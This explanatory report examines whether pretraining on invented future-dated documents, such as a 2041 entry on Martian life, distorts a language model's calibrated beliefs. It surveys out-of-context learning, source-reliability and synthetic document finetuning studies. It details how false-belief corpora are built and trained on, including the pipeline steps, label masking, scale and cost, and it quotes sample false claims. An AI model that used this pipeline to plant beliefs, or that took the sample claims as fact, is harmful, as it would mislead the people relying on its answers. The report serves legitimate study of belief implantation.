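# Pretraining on fabricated retrospective documents and its effect on model belief calibration

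## What fabricated retrospectives and calibration are

A fabricated retrospective is an invented document that looks back from a later date and reports a contested question as settled. A contested question is one that informed people disagree about given present evidence. Language models get nearly all their information from text, and whoever supplies that text can include accounts of events that have not happened. Training on these accounts might make a model more confident about the question. Whether any added confidence fits the evidence is a question of calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims prove true.

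Here is a specimen, an encyclopedia entry "from 2041" on a question that is open in 2026:

> **Life on Mars (historical controversy).** For more than a century scientists disagreed about whether Mars had ever supported life. The dispute ended in 2036, when three laboratories found fossil microbes in rock cores from an ancient river delta. By 2041 schoolbooks mentioned the earlier doubts mainly as an example of scientific caution.

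The entry presents its conclusion as background, without arguing for it, in the past tense and with detail that usually accompanies a real event. A forecast on the same subject would carry today's date and express doubt, such as by giving a 30% chance that returned samples show signs of past life. A story labelled as fiction could contain every sentence of the entry, but readers would know from the label that the writer isn't claiming any of it is true. A counterfactual makes the outcome depend on a condition, as in "If the cores held fossil microbes, the dispute would end."

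Fabricated retrospectives most closely resemble plain misinformation. An article claiming that a rover has already photographed fossil microbes is false today, and anyone with the mission's records can prove it. Nobody can prove today that the 2041 entry is false, and it might come true. The entry is flawed because its writer had no access to the events it describes, and it would still be flawed if Mars did once have life.

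Nobody appears to have tested this directly by training a model on many such entries, asking it about the open questions, and scoring its probabilities as the answers came in. The evidence comes from related experiments in which researchers trained models on documents that assume a false fact (a method Anthropic researchers call synthetic document finetuning), on text with future dates, on labelled fiction, and on mixtures of true and false accounts.

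### The stages of training

A language model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the weights to give more probability to the token that did come next, over trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific writing and code. Continued pretraining applies the same objective to an existing model with new text, and developers often call it mid-training when it comes between pretraining and post-training. Post-training covers the later stages, which turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it to imitate good answers and to earn rewards. Finetuning is a looser term for any further training on a smaller and usually narrower set of text.

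*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly released models, gives current proportions for the stages of training. The team pretrained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained it with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. In post-training, they trained copies of the model in five domains, such as search and tool use, using an automatic verifier to score the results. They then merged the copies and finetuned the merged model on demonstrations. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) ranks the stages' datasets in the same order of size and notes that the last is often orders of magnitude smaller than the first.

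The proportions matter because a thousand copies of the Mars entry would be a negligible share of 15 trillion tokens but could be most of a narrow finetuning set. Pretraining corpora already commonly include synthetic text, which is generated by software. Roughly 10 trillion of *K2-Horizon*'s pretraining tokens were synthetic. Synthetic text need not be false, and much of it is worked mathematics, code and rewrites of existing documents. But a developer could use existing tools to add fabricated retrospectives to a corpus.

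### Predicting a document without asserting it

Training on the 2041 entry rewards the model for giving high probability to each token, given the tokens before it. After "The dispute ended in 2036, when three laboratories found", a good predictor gives high probability to words that describe a discovery. Recognising the kind of document helps the model do this, and the reward does not depend on whether Mars had life.

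Statisticians describe this with a hidden context. In the version that *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) adopts, each document has an unobserved context that changes which words are likely. If the context is "friends in a bar", then "beer" and "wine" gain probability; a predictor that has lost track of the bar might continue with a three-course menu. Applied to a question with a yes-or-no answer, the best prediction is an average over the kinds of document that the prompt might belong to:

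P(yes | prompt) = Σ P(kind | prompt) × P(yes | prompt, kind)

Suppose that fabricated retrospectives always answer "yes" and that all other text on the question splits evenly between "yes" and "no". If a plainly worded question has a 2% chance of being the start of a retrospective, the best predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5, or 51%. If the prompt has the heading "Encyclopedia, 2041 edition" and the chance of a retrospective rises to 90%, the probability of "yes" rises to 95%. The two probabilities are consistent because they are predictions about different texts.

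*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a small example of this, using an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. Type A authors accept one set of propositions, type B authors accept another, and type O authors accept both, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without author labels, and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the trained network produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and the remaining 36% fitted only an O author. A simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A propositions 89% of the time.

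The network had learned to continue each author's article without adopting any one author's view. Andreas concludes that when a model is trained on authors with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any given proposition. The beliefs belong to the authors it models in context.

In his encyclopedia, though, the three types were equally common and every article was consistent with its type. The averaging formula also shows that the separation fails if nearly all the text on some question consists of retrospectives, or if nothing distinguishes them from ordinary reference works. Even a neutral prompt then probably belongs with the retrospectives, and the best prediction is "yes" everywhere. Next-token prediction therefore allows a model to keep the claim within the frame of the 2041 entry but doesn't guarantee that it will.

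Users usually ask a finished assistant questions rather than asking it to continue an encyclopedia, and post-training has shaped how it answers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters, and treats post-training as refining one of them, the Assistant. On this account, attributing beliefs to the model itself is risky, but attributing them to the Assistant is sensible, just as we can say what a character in a novel believes. The practical concern is then whether the Assistant, which is supposed to answer truthfully from the present day, adopts a claim written in the voice of an imaginary encyclopedist in 2041.

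### Credence and how to read it

A model's credence in a claim is the probability it gives to that claim. Philosophers use "credence" for a person's degree of belief, and whether the term applies to models is disputed. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information about the world is not enough for belief, which requires the right kind of internal state. Even in minds that have beliefs, many states represent the world without being beliefs. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) takes up the work of Herrmann and Levinstein, who require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before attributing a belief, so a single verbal report would not be enough. In support of the term, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) found that one hidden quantity, inferred from a model's outputs and interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict how highly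 capable models would answer new prompts. This result is enough to justify using "credence" as a tool for prediction, as this report does.

Researchers read a credence in three ways.

**Stated probability.** The simplest method is to ask the model how likely the claim is. This works on any chatbot and captures what users see, but the answers are often uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results in which small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* recounts Freedman and Toni's finding that models' stated probabilities also break basic axioms of probability theory. One such axiom is that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100%.

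**Token probability.** A researcher can instead put the claim in the prompt, ask whether it is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and record the probability that the model gives to each letter before it produces any answer. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses the share that goes to A:

credence = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

With 0.42 on A and 0.28 on B, the credence is 60%. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) does much the same with words, separately adding up the probabilities of all tokens that would signal "true" and all that would signal "false". This method requires access to the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. The credence is also specific to one prompt. If a question happens to look like the start of a reference article, the averaging described above could shift the model's answer toward the retrospective's,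 and the number would then reflect the question's framing as much as the claim.

Using stated probabilities instead of token probabilities to measure a model's confidence can change a result. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of African languages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a test of general knowledge was 0.561 for stated probabilities and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two gaps were about equal. Earlier comparisons gave conflicting results about which measure is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how the researcher sets up the comparison, even when the answers are the same.

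The third method, the **truth probe**, uses a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a sentence, instead of its output. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to separate statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. It might detect a difference between what the model represents and what it has learned to say. But Levinstein and Herrmann showed that probes could fail on something as elementary as negation, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the suspicion this raised, that a probe may pick up some feature that merely accompanies truth in its training examples. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer of the network onward, but between the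 fourth and tenth layers they marked true negated statements as false and false ones as true. This fault disappeared in the middle layers. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally do not carry over from one task to another, though they do better when the tasks are similar.

This is awkward for contested questions, because researchers must train a probe on statements whose truth they know and then apply it to a statement whose truth nobody knows. A probe score of 0.7 also doesn't automatically mean 70%. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), the score at which a claim counts as believed depends on the model, the subject and the probe. Probes are still useful, though. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a successful probe shows that the activations carry information correlated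 with the property, and that if every attempted probe fails, that is good evidence that the information is missing.

Measures of a model's credence can disagree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model may have well-calibrated token probabilities but badly calibrated statements, or the reverse, and adds behaviour such as hedging or refusal as a further signal. A shift in several of these measures after training is therefore much better evidence of a changed credence than a shift in only one.

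Many experiments report the belief rate, which is the share of a model's answers that agree with an implanted claim. This differs from the model's credence, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, a model with a credence of 60% in the claim will have a belief rate of 100% if it always gives the answer it considers more likely.

### Calibration and the Brier score

If a model holds ten claims at 70% confidence and seven prove true, it is well calibrated on that set. If only five prove true, it is overconfident, and if nine do, it is underconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so a single false claim held at 70% does not show that 70% was the wrong confidence.

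The Brier score measures the quality of forecasts. It is the average, over all claims, of the squared difference between the probability given to a claim and its outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). A lower score is better. For the ten claims at 70%, each true one contributes 0.3² = 0.09 and each false one 0.7² = 0.49. With seven true, the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

| Probability given to all ten claims | Number that prove true | Brier score |
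|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 7 | 0.27 |
| 70% | 5 | 0.29 |
| 70% | 9 | 0.13 |
| 50% | any | 0.25 |

The second row shows the cost of excess confidence: the same seven claims came true, and the score got worse. The fourth row is a warning against reading the Brier score as a pure measure of calibration. There the model was underconfident and still scored better than the well-calibrated model in the first row, because its claims were easier to call. When a model gives every claim the same probability p and a share q of them prove true, the score splits into two parts:

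Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the calibration error. The second part depends only on how mixed the outcomes were, so no choice of p can reduce it.

Contested questions are also difficult because their outcomes are not yet known. A researcher can wait for them, or can use questions that have resolved since the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text covers no events. Until a question resolves, the only standard is how far a fabricated retrospective, taken as evidence, should move a reader's credence.

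### What a careful reader should infer

Probability theory has a definite answer. Turn the credence into odds, so that 50% becomes 1 to 1 and 80% becomes 4 to 1. Then:

new odds = old odds × P(document | claim true) / P(document | claim false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable this document would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The meaning of the document's sentences matters only through this comparison. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails, in either case by two to one. A speaker flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads depends on how the speaker chose what to report. If the speaker picked those three flips in advance,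 each head doubles the odds, and the listener should reach 8 to 1, or 89%. If the speaker's rule was to report every head, the other seven flips were tails, so the odds are 1 to 16, or about 6%.

So the reader of the Mars entry has to ask how it was produced. Suppose a developer ordered an entry in which life is found, and would have ordered the same one whatever the truth about Mars. The document is then equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a credence of 50% stays at 50%. Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes a similar case with a human writer. An advocate sells his services to the owner of one of two boxes, writes at the bottom of the page that this box contains the diamond, and only then fills in the reasons above, so his conclusion is evidence of which owner paid more.

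Other authors may choose the ending they think likelier. Suppose a well-read planetary scientist does this and is right 60% of the time. She writes "life" with probability 0.6 if there was life and 0.4 if there was not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so a reader at 50% should move to 60%. That shift comes from her judgement. The date 2041 and the three laboratories add no evidence, so she could have conveyed as much by saying "probably".

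If a developer generates ten documents from her one opinion, such as an encyclopedia entry, a museum caption and an obituary of one of the discoverers, a reader who wrongly counts them as independent multiplies the odds by 1.5 ten times. Since 1.5¹⁰ is about 58, the reader's credence rises from 50% to about 98%. The correct figure is still 60%, because anyone who has read the first document already knows her opinion, and each of the other nine has a likelihood ratio of 1. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) explains the general principle that the joint effect of two pieces of evidence can't be worked out from their separate effects without knowing how they depend on each other. Counting the documents as independent also damages calibration. If half of all such claims proved true, a reader at 50% on every one would have a Brier score of 0.25, and a reader pushed to 98% on every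 one would have a score of about 0.48.

A reader should consider who wrote a document and why, and whether it only repeats an earlier one. The next-token prediction objective has no term for either. A model might still learn to consider both, since knowing about sources helps with prediction, but only experiments can show whether it does.

A second rule follows from the first. Yudkowsky calls it conservation of expected evidence, in an essay of that name from 2007. The credence a reader should expect to have after seeing the evidence, averaged over everything the evidence might turn out to be, equals the credence the reader has now:

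P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

H is the claim and E is the evidence. The planetary scientist follows the rule. Before opening her entry, a reader at 50% is equally likely to find "life" and move to 60% or to find "no life" and move to 40%, so the average is still 50%. A corpus in which every document on the question reaches the same predetermined ending breaks the rule if it changes the credence at all. If a developer who is at 50% on Martian life can predict that the corpus will move a model from 50% to 80%, the rise does not reflect anything learned about Mars.

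Abram Demski points out in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) that the rule allows people to predict the direction in which a belief will move, although it is often overstated as ruling this out. If someone is 90% confident in a general law and runs a test that would expose it half the time if it were false, there is a 95% chance that the test will find nothing and their confidence will rise to about 95%. In the remaining 5% of cases, it falls to zero. The small likely rise and the large unlikely fall cancel out. A predictable rise in confidence is therefore suspicious only when no possible fall balances it, as with a corpus whose ending was never in doubt.

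Demski also describes taking the lesson of the hired advocate too far and ignoring any argument from someone who had settled on the conclusion first. That standard would mean rejecting a mathematical proof because its author never looked for a refutation. A valid proof is decisive whoever wrote it, and weaker arguments differ from it in degree. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, explains why in terms of the ratio. A convincing case is hard to construct for many false claims, so one is somewhat more likely to exist if the claim is true.

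A fabricated retrospective can therefore move a careful reader if it contains a good argument. Suppose that the 2041 entry showed, from measurements already public in 2026, that no lifeless process could have produced certain mineral grains on Mars. The reader can look up the measurements and follow the chemistry. If both hold, the reader's credence should rise, even though the date is false. *Argument Screens Off Authority* writes this as P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument), meaning that once a reader fully understands an argument, the standing of whoever made it adds almost nothing. The fossil microbes of 2036 should not raise the reader's credence, because the reader cannot check them and a writer can invent them as easily for a false claim as for a true one.

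How far a reader should update depends on what they expected. Demski advises estimating how persuasive a one-sided case would look regardless of whether it was true, given that its author could choose the evidence, and updating on how far the actual case differs from that estimate. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the same test to an article that arrives in the post. The article should raise the reader's credence if its evidence is stronger than expected, and lower it if the evidence is weaker. If an entry's author was free to choose the best available case for life on Mars and still made a poor one, the entry is a small reason to think that there was no life there.

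## How training text changes answers when it is not in the prompt

When a user pastes the Mars entry into the prompt, the model has the text in front of it, as a careful reader does. This in-context reading leaves the weights unchanged, and the entry has no further effect once the conversation ends. Training on the entry changes the weights, so the entry can affect an answer months later to someone who has never seen it. Researchers call this out-of-context learning, the use of information from training text that is absent from the prompt.

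Every model uses training text that is not in the prompt when it names the capital of France. The early experiments tested whether a model would also act on a statement that appeared only in its training text, when the prompt gave no hint that the statement was relevant.

### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether a model could read about a safety test in training and later use that knowledge to pass it. To test this on a small scale, they invented seven chatbots, each with one job. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Quokka replies to everything with the same stock phrase. They finetuned GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, on descriptions of these chatbots, but not on examples of their replies. They then gave it a question in English and asked how Pangolin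 would respond. The correct response was in German, but the prompt didn't mention German.

Training on 300 identical copies of each description had almost no effect. At most 6% of responses were right, compared with 2% before training, and the team attributed the difference to noise. They then had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. Worked examples from three other chatbots had no effect without the paraphrases, but when the team used both, GPT-3 averaged between 5% and 42%, depending on how they worded the prompt.

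The paraphrases contained no information that the copies lacked, so a careful reader would have given them no extra weight. Yet training on the paraphrases had a clear effect, while training on the copies had none. Retrospectives that all report the same fossil microbes would vary in wording in the same way.

Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With one prompt, the largest model always produced Quokka's phrase, got 60% of the calling codes right and never answered in German. Models could state a chatbot's job much more easily than they could do it, and even the smallest could state it in reply to a prompt they had not seen. A model that can repeat the Mars entry may therefore answer all other questions as it did before training on it.

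Berglund and colleagues also tried prompts that named only "Latent's AI assistant", so the model had to combine a description of Pangolin with a separate document saying that the company Latent made it. The best model scored 9%. Word order mattered too. A model trained on a sentence that began with an invented man's name and said he was mayor of Icardsville in 2014 could not supply the name when the prompt began with the office. This failure, later known as the reversal curse, suggests that an entry headed "Life on Mars" would affect answers about Mars more than a biography that starts with an invented discoverer would.

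Two of their other tests bear on pretraining. In one, they mixed the descriptions with ordinary web text, and accuracy fell only modestly even when web text made up 80% of the training set, though real pretraining would dilute the descriptions far more. In the other, they gave a smaller model a second stage of training that rewarded positive film reviews and, ten times as strongly, writing in German. The prompt mentioned Pangolin but not German. Models trained on Pangolin's description were soon replying in German 88% of the time, while models that had not been trained on it never earned the larger reward. So post-training can amplify a document's weak influence on a model if the resulting behavior earns reward.

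### Inferring what no document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, removed the statement itself and left only indirect evidence. In one task, they called a real city "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 to predict its distance from known cities. One example put it 16,900 km from Sydney. One such distance narrows the location to a circle, a second narrows it to at most two points, and a third usually decides between them. The city was Paris, but the training documents gave only its distances from other cities, not its name or country.

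The team used about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. They left out known cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one because these would have made the task too easy, and they added noise to the distances so that the model could not match them to memorised figures. When asked which city the label stood for, the finetuned models answered correctly 56% of the time. The team also asked which food people eat there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, and the models gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

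GPT-3.5 essentially failed at this task when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and no room to write out its reasoning. The finetuned models therefore probably learned the city's identity during training, rather than recalling distances and working out the city when asked. Treutlein and colleagues chose tasks suited to showing this ability, and they found it unreliable on more complex ones.

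Of these experiments, their coin task comes closest to showing a change in credence. They trained models on the results of individual coin flips and then asked for the probability of heads. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time with 90% confidence. The models' answers were often wrong, but models trained on the 80% coin gave more probability to "0.8" than models trained on the 70% coin did. That comparison alone identified the coin correctly for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

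If a model counted each fabricated retrospective as an observed outcome, like a coin flip, a corpus in which every entry ends with the discovery of fossil microbes could raise the probability it assigns to that discovery. This could happen even if the model did not accept any particular entry as a true report. It is unknown whether models count story endings this way.

Models have since become better at combining facts internally. In *Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Owain Evans (2026) gives the example of a model correctly naming Camilo José Cela when asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, without writing out any steps. Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 posts report that recent models can link two or three facts this way. GPT-3's low scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems.

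Other work has shown models inferring a character from narrow training. Betley and colleagues trained a model to choose risky financial options, with the word "risk" removed from the data, and it then described itself as risk-loving. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another of their experiments, in which training a model to give 19th-century bird names made it generally behave as if it came from the 19th century. A corpus of entries from 2041 could have a similar effect. The model might start answering as a speaker from 2041, for whom the microbes are a long-established fact, and a user who didn't know this would see only a confident "yes".

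### Learning whom to trust

The documents in these experiments were accurate within the limited setting of each experiment. A fabricated retrospective is not accurate, so it matters whether a model can learn to take a text's source into account, as a careful reader would.

Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training set also included descriptions with no source, which showed which outlet was right. They then asked the model about the other 20. It gave TechNews's description 98% of the time when TechNews had always been right, 92% when it had been right three times in four, and 60% when the outlets were equally reliable. These figures measure only which description the model recalled. Early attempts to get it to act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive.

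Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, examined whether a source's record affects how far a model absorbs new statements from it. They took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Questions such as "When was xyz born?" kept their true answers. Separate training examples, called definitions, linked a string to a name, and each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. The team finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

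| Stage | Tag | Definition names | Training questions about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | the right person | yes |
| 1 | Unreliable | the wrong person | yes |
| 2 | Reliable | the right person | none |
| 2 | Unreliable | the right person | none |

In stage 1, the model could learn that definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the questions and that the others contradicted them. Stage 2 introduced 400 new people under each tag. All the new definitions were correct, and nothing in the training data confirmed or contradicted them, so the only relevant difference was the tag. When asked about the new people, the model answered more accurately about those whose definitions had the reliable tag.

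Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe this effect as small but statistically significant. The gap was substantially wider when they asked directly who a string stood for. The gap also depended on how often the tag had been right in stage 1. A tag that was right only half the time made no difference, but with a tag that was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether the definition fitted the questions. On one test, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag. At least part of the effect may therefore come from the model discounting a source that was often wrong.

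The model learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well. This is direct evidence that a model can predict a document without taking its content as true. But in stage 1, the false definitions still slightly lowered accuracy on the questions they contradicted.

How the effect arises is uncertain. In the 2024 summary *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov considers the idea that the tags simply came to mean "is" and "isn't". This would explain how the model reads a tagged sentence in its prompt, but not why the tag affects how training on the sentence changes the weights. A second idea is that the model remembers which tag a definition had and uses it to decide whether to ignore the definition when answering. However, a probe of the model's activations during a question could not detect which tag the definition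 had.

The best-supported account is that the discount for unreliable sources applies while the model is learning, so the model doesn't need to recall the source later. Each training example changes the weights in the direction that would improve the model's prediction of that example. After stage 1, the direction for a new definition was closer to the direction for questions about the same person when the definition had the reliable tag than when it had the unreliable tag. Learning a definition with the reliable tag therefore also helped with the questions.

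The effect shrank when the team computed each weight change from a larger batch of examples, and it effectively disappeared when they used nearly the whole training set at once. Accuracy also fell overall in those runs, so the cause is hard to identify. Nobody has shown the effect with the kind of data developers use to train real models.

### When credibility made no difference

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked for the same effect in more natural text. They had trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on generated documents that all treated a false claim as true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. To test credibility, they had Anthropic's Claude write four revised versions of the documents. One attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody. The fourth replaced technical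 language with everyday wording.

The model adopted the false facts equally often whether the documents named real institutions, invented ones or none. Rewriting the documents in everyday language lowered the belief rate on some measures, particularly one that showed the model highly technical descriptions of the true and false versions. Slocum and colleagues caution that this rewriting changed much more than a few names and often made the documents more generic, so the cause of the drop is unclear. In a related test, they started with poor documents, some of which had unfilled placeholders for names. Making these documents more realistic helped much less than making them consistent and direct about the false fact.

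This seems to conflict with the tag experiment because the two made different comparisons. The unreliable tag had a record of being wrong about a thousand people, while an invented institute has no record, and training could not give it a bad one because every document in the corpus agreed. The result for the unseen tag is consistent with this, since the model did not penalise that unknown source either.

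The number of documents may also have hidden a small effect of the institution's fame. Suppose each document from a famous institution multiplied the odds of the false claim by 1.002, and each document from an unknown one by 1.001. Starting from even odds, 1,000 documents would raise the model's belief in the claim to 88% in the first case and 73% in the second. After 40,000 documents, the usual number in these experiments, both figures would be indistinguishable from 100%. This can't be the whole explanation, because everyday wording lowered some scores, so those measures could still change.

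The tags were also easier to learn from because each was a fixed string at the start of a short sentence, whereas the institutions' names varied and appeared throughout documents of about 500 tokens. A better test would first give some invented institutes a record of errors, then have them report the false fact in a small number of documents. If the model still believed them as readily as institutes without such a record, the tag result would probably not extend to ordinary prose.

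### An impossible date as the only warning

A human reader can tell from the date 2041 alone that the Mars entry is invented. A model trained on the entry sees the same date, and the tag experiment shows that a model can learn to discount documents with a particular mark. But the model in that experiment learned to do so because other training text contradicted the marked documents. Ordinary text about life on Mars can't show that the 2041 entries are wrong while the question is still open.

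The rest of the entry might even lead the model to treat future dates as a sign of reliability. A well-made retrospective describes the background accurately, including the long dispute and the reasons for doubt, and other training text confirms all of this. If the model learns about dates as it learned about tags, it will associate "2041" with mostly true statements, which may make it more likely to treat the invented discovery as true.

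Ordinary pretraining could teach the opposite lesson, since it includes old stories set in years that have since passed and news of what happened in those years, but only if the model can recognise that a text was written before the date it claims. That is much harder than recognising a fixed string, because the year 2041 is impossible only relative to the present, and training documents don't come with today's date. A model might point out the problem when its prompt contains the entry and the current date, and still absorb the claim in training.

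An impossible date alone is therefore unlikely to offer much protection, and a large number of varied documents would probably weaken that protection further. The date should work better if the corpus also contains entries in the same style that give wrong answers to settled questions, alongside ordinary text that gives the right ones. Those entries would have to be consistently wrong, because the tag results suggest that the model would learn to ignore the date if they were right half the time.

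## Training a model on documents that assume a false fact

The credibility test described above used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to train the model on the false baking temperature. SDF is the closest tested method to training on a library of fabricated retrospectives, because every document takes its claim for granted, as the Mars entry does. The main difference is that SDF claims usually concern the past or present and the researchers know they are false, whereas the retrospectives address contested questions that nobody can answer yet.

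Wang, Griffin and colleagues (April 2025) gave the first full account of the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, building on two earlier studies. They wanted to plant false beliefs, for example to replace a model's dangerous knowledge with harmless errors. The method is still in use. For *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) mostly followed the version that Slocum and colleagues published in October 2025.

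### Building the corpus

SDF starts with a universe context, which describes the imaginary world in several paragraphs. One context that Slocum and colleagues used supports the false claim that financial traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Its invented details include a discoverer called Dr. Elena Marconi, an analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans that explain the effect, and a hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%. Such details make the claim more believable and settle questions that a bare claim would leave open. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, for instance, the documents would need to be consistent about whether a year on Earth was still the same length.

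A language model then picks out the key facts in the context and takes each one through four steps:

1. It lists kinds of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
2. It expands each kind into ideas for specific documents.
3. It writes several documents for each idea.
4. It critiques and rewrites each document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the universe context.

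Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step greatly increased belief. They corrected this in June 2025 after finding a bug. The model writing the first drafts had not been shown the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, rewriting gave only a modest benefit.

A later version of the pipeline, described in Sutradhar and Roger's *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026), also varies how the documents treat the claim. Some state it outright, while others elaborate on it, mention it in passing or assume it as background. A final edit removes hedging and any allusion to the true fact. One false claim used in the paper is that Jupiter's Great Red Spot disappeared in December 2026. In a sample document, a writer mourns the storm and adds, "Textbooks now say 'was.'" The document has the form of a fabricated retrospective, although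 the storm's disappearance was never a contested question.

### Training on it

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. Generating them with Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, cost about $80. They added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, to predict the combined text.

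They also put the label DOCTAG at the start of every synthetic document and masked it, so the model saw the label but wasn't trained to predict it. The label and the web pages were meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim where it didn't belong. Without them, a model trained on a false account of the drug Relyvrio might mention the drug to a user who wanted advice on a career in health policy. Even with both, the model mentioned the subject of its false claim slightly more often than the original model did.

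The DOCTAG label appeared on every synthetic document and on none of the web pages, so a model could have predicted all the training text well by using the false claim only after the label. The trained models still asserted their false claims in ordinary conversations without the label. The web pages probably did little to prevent this, since few of 40,000 random pages would mention the usual temperature for baking a cake. Leaving the label unmasked lowered the belief rate on some tests compared with masking it.

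The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Pretraining changes all the weights, but using LoRA probably doesn't make SDF look more effective than it is. When Wang and colleagues compared LoRA with training all the weights, training all the weights implanted highly implausible claims more strongly.

Two other differences are more serious. Half of the training documents here were about a single claim, whereas the same 20 million tokens would make up about one in every 750,000 tokens of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus. The model had also already finished post-training, so the false documents were the last thing it learned from. Retrospectives in a pretraining corpus would come before post-training, which might weaken their effect. Wang and colleagues trained some of their SDF models further on worked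 mathematics and found no drop in belief, but this is much less training than a full post-training run.

### Measuring how deep a belief goes

A model could learn to repeat a sentence about cakes and still use the correct temperature in a recipe. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pretraining. They looked at whether the model applies the claim to related matters (generality), whether it keeps to the claim under challenge (robustness), and whether its activations resemble those for true statements (internal representation). They tested 24 false claims in four classes of plausibility, usually training a separate model on each:

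| Class | Claims | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Honeybees defending their colony can fly faster than 80 mph | Basic knowledge contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | The claim sounds plausible, but closer knowledge contradicts it |
| Before cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution | News in the training data contradicts the claim |
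| After cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing in the training data contradicts the claim |

To test generality, the team gave the model tasks that involved the claim without asking about it directly. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot their ovens run. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer was consistent with the false claim or the true one.

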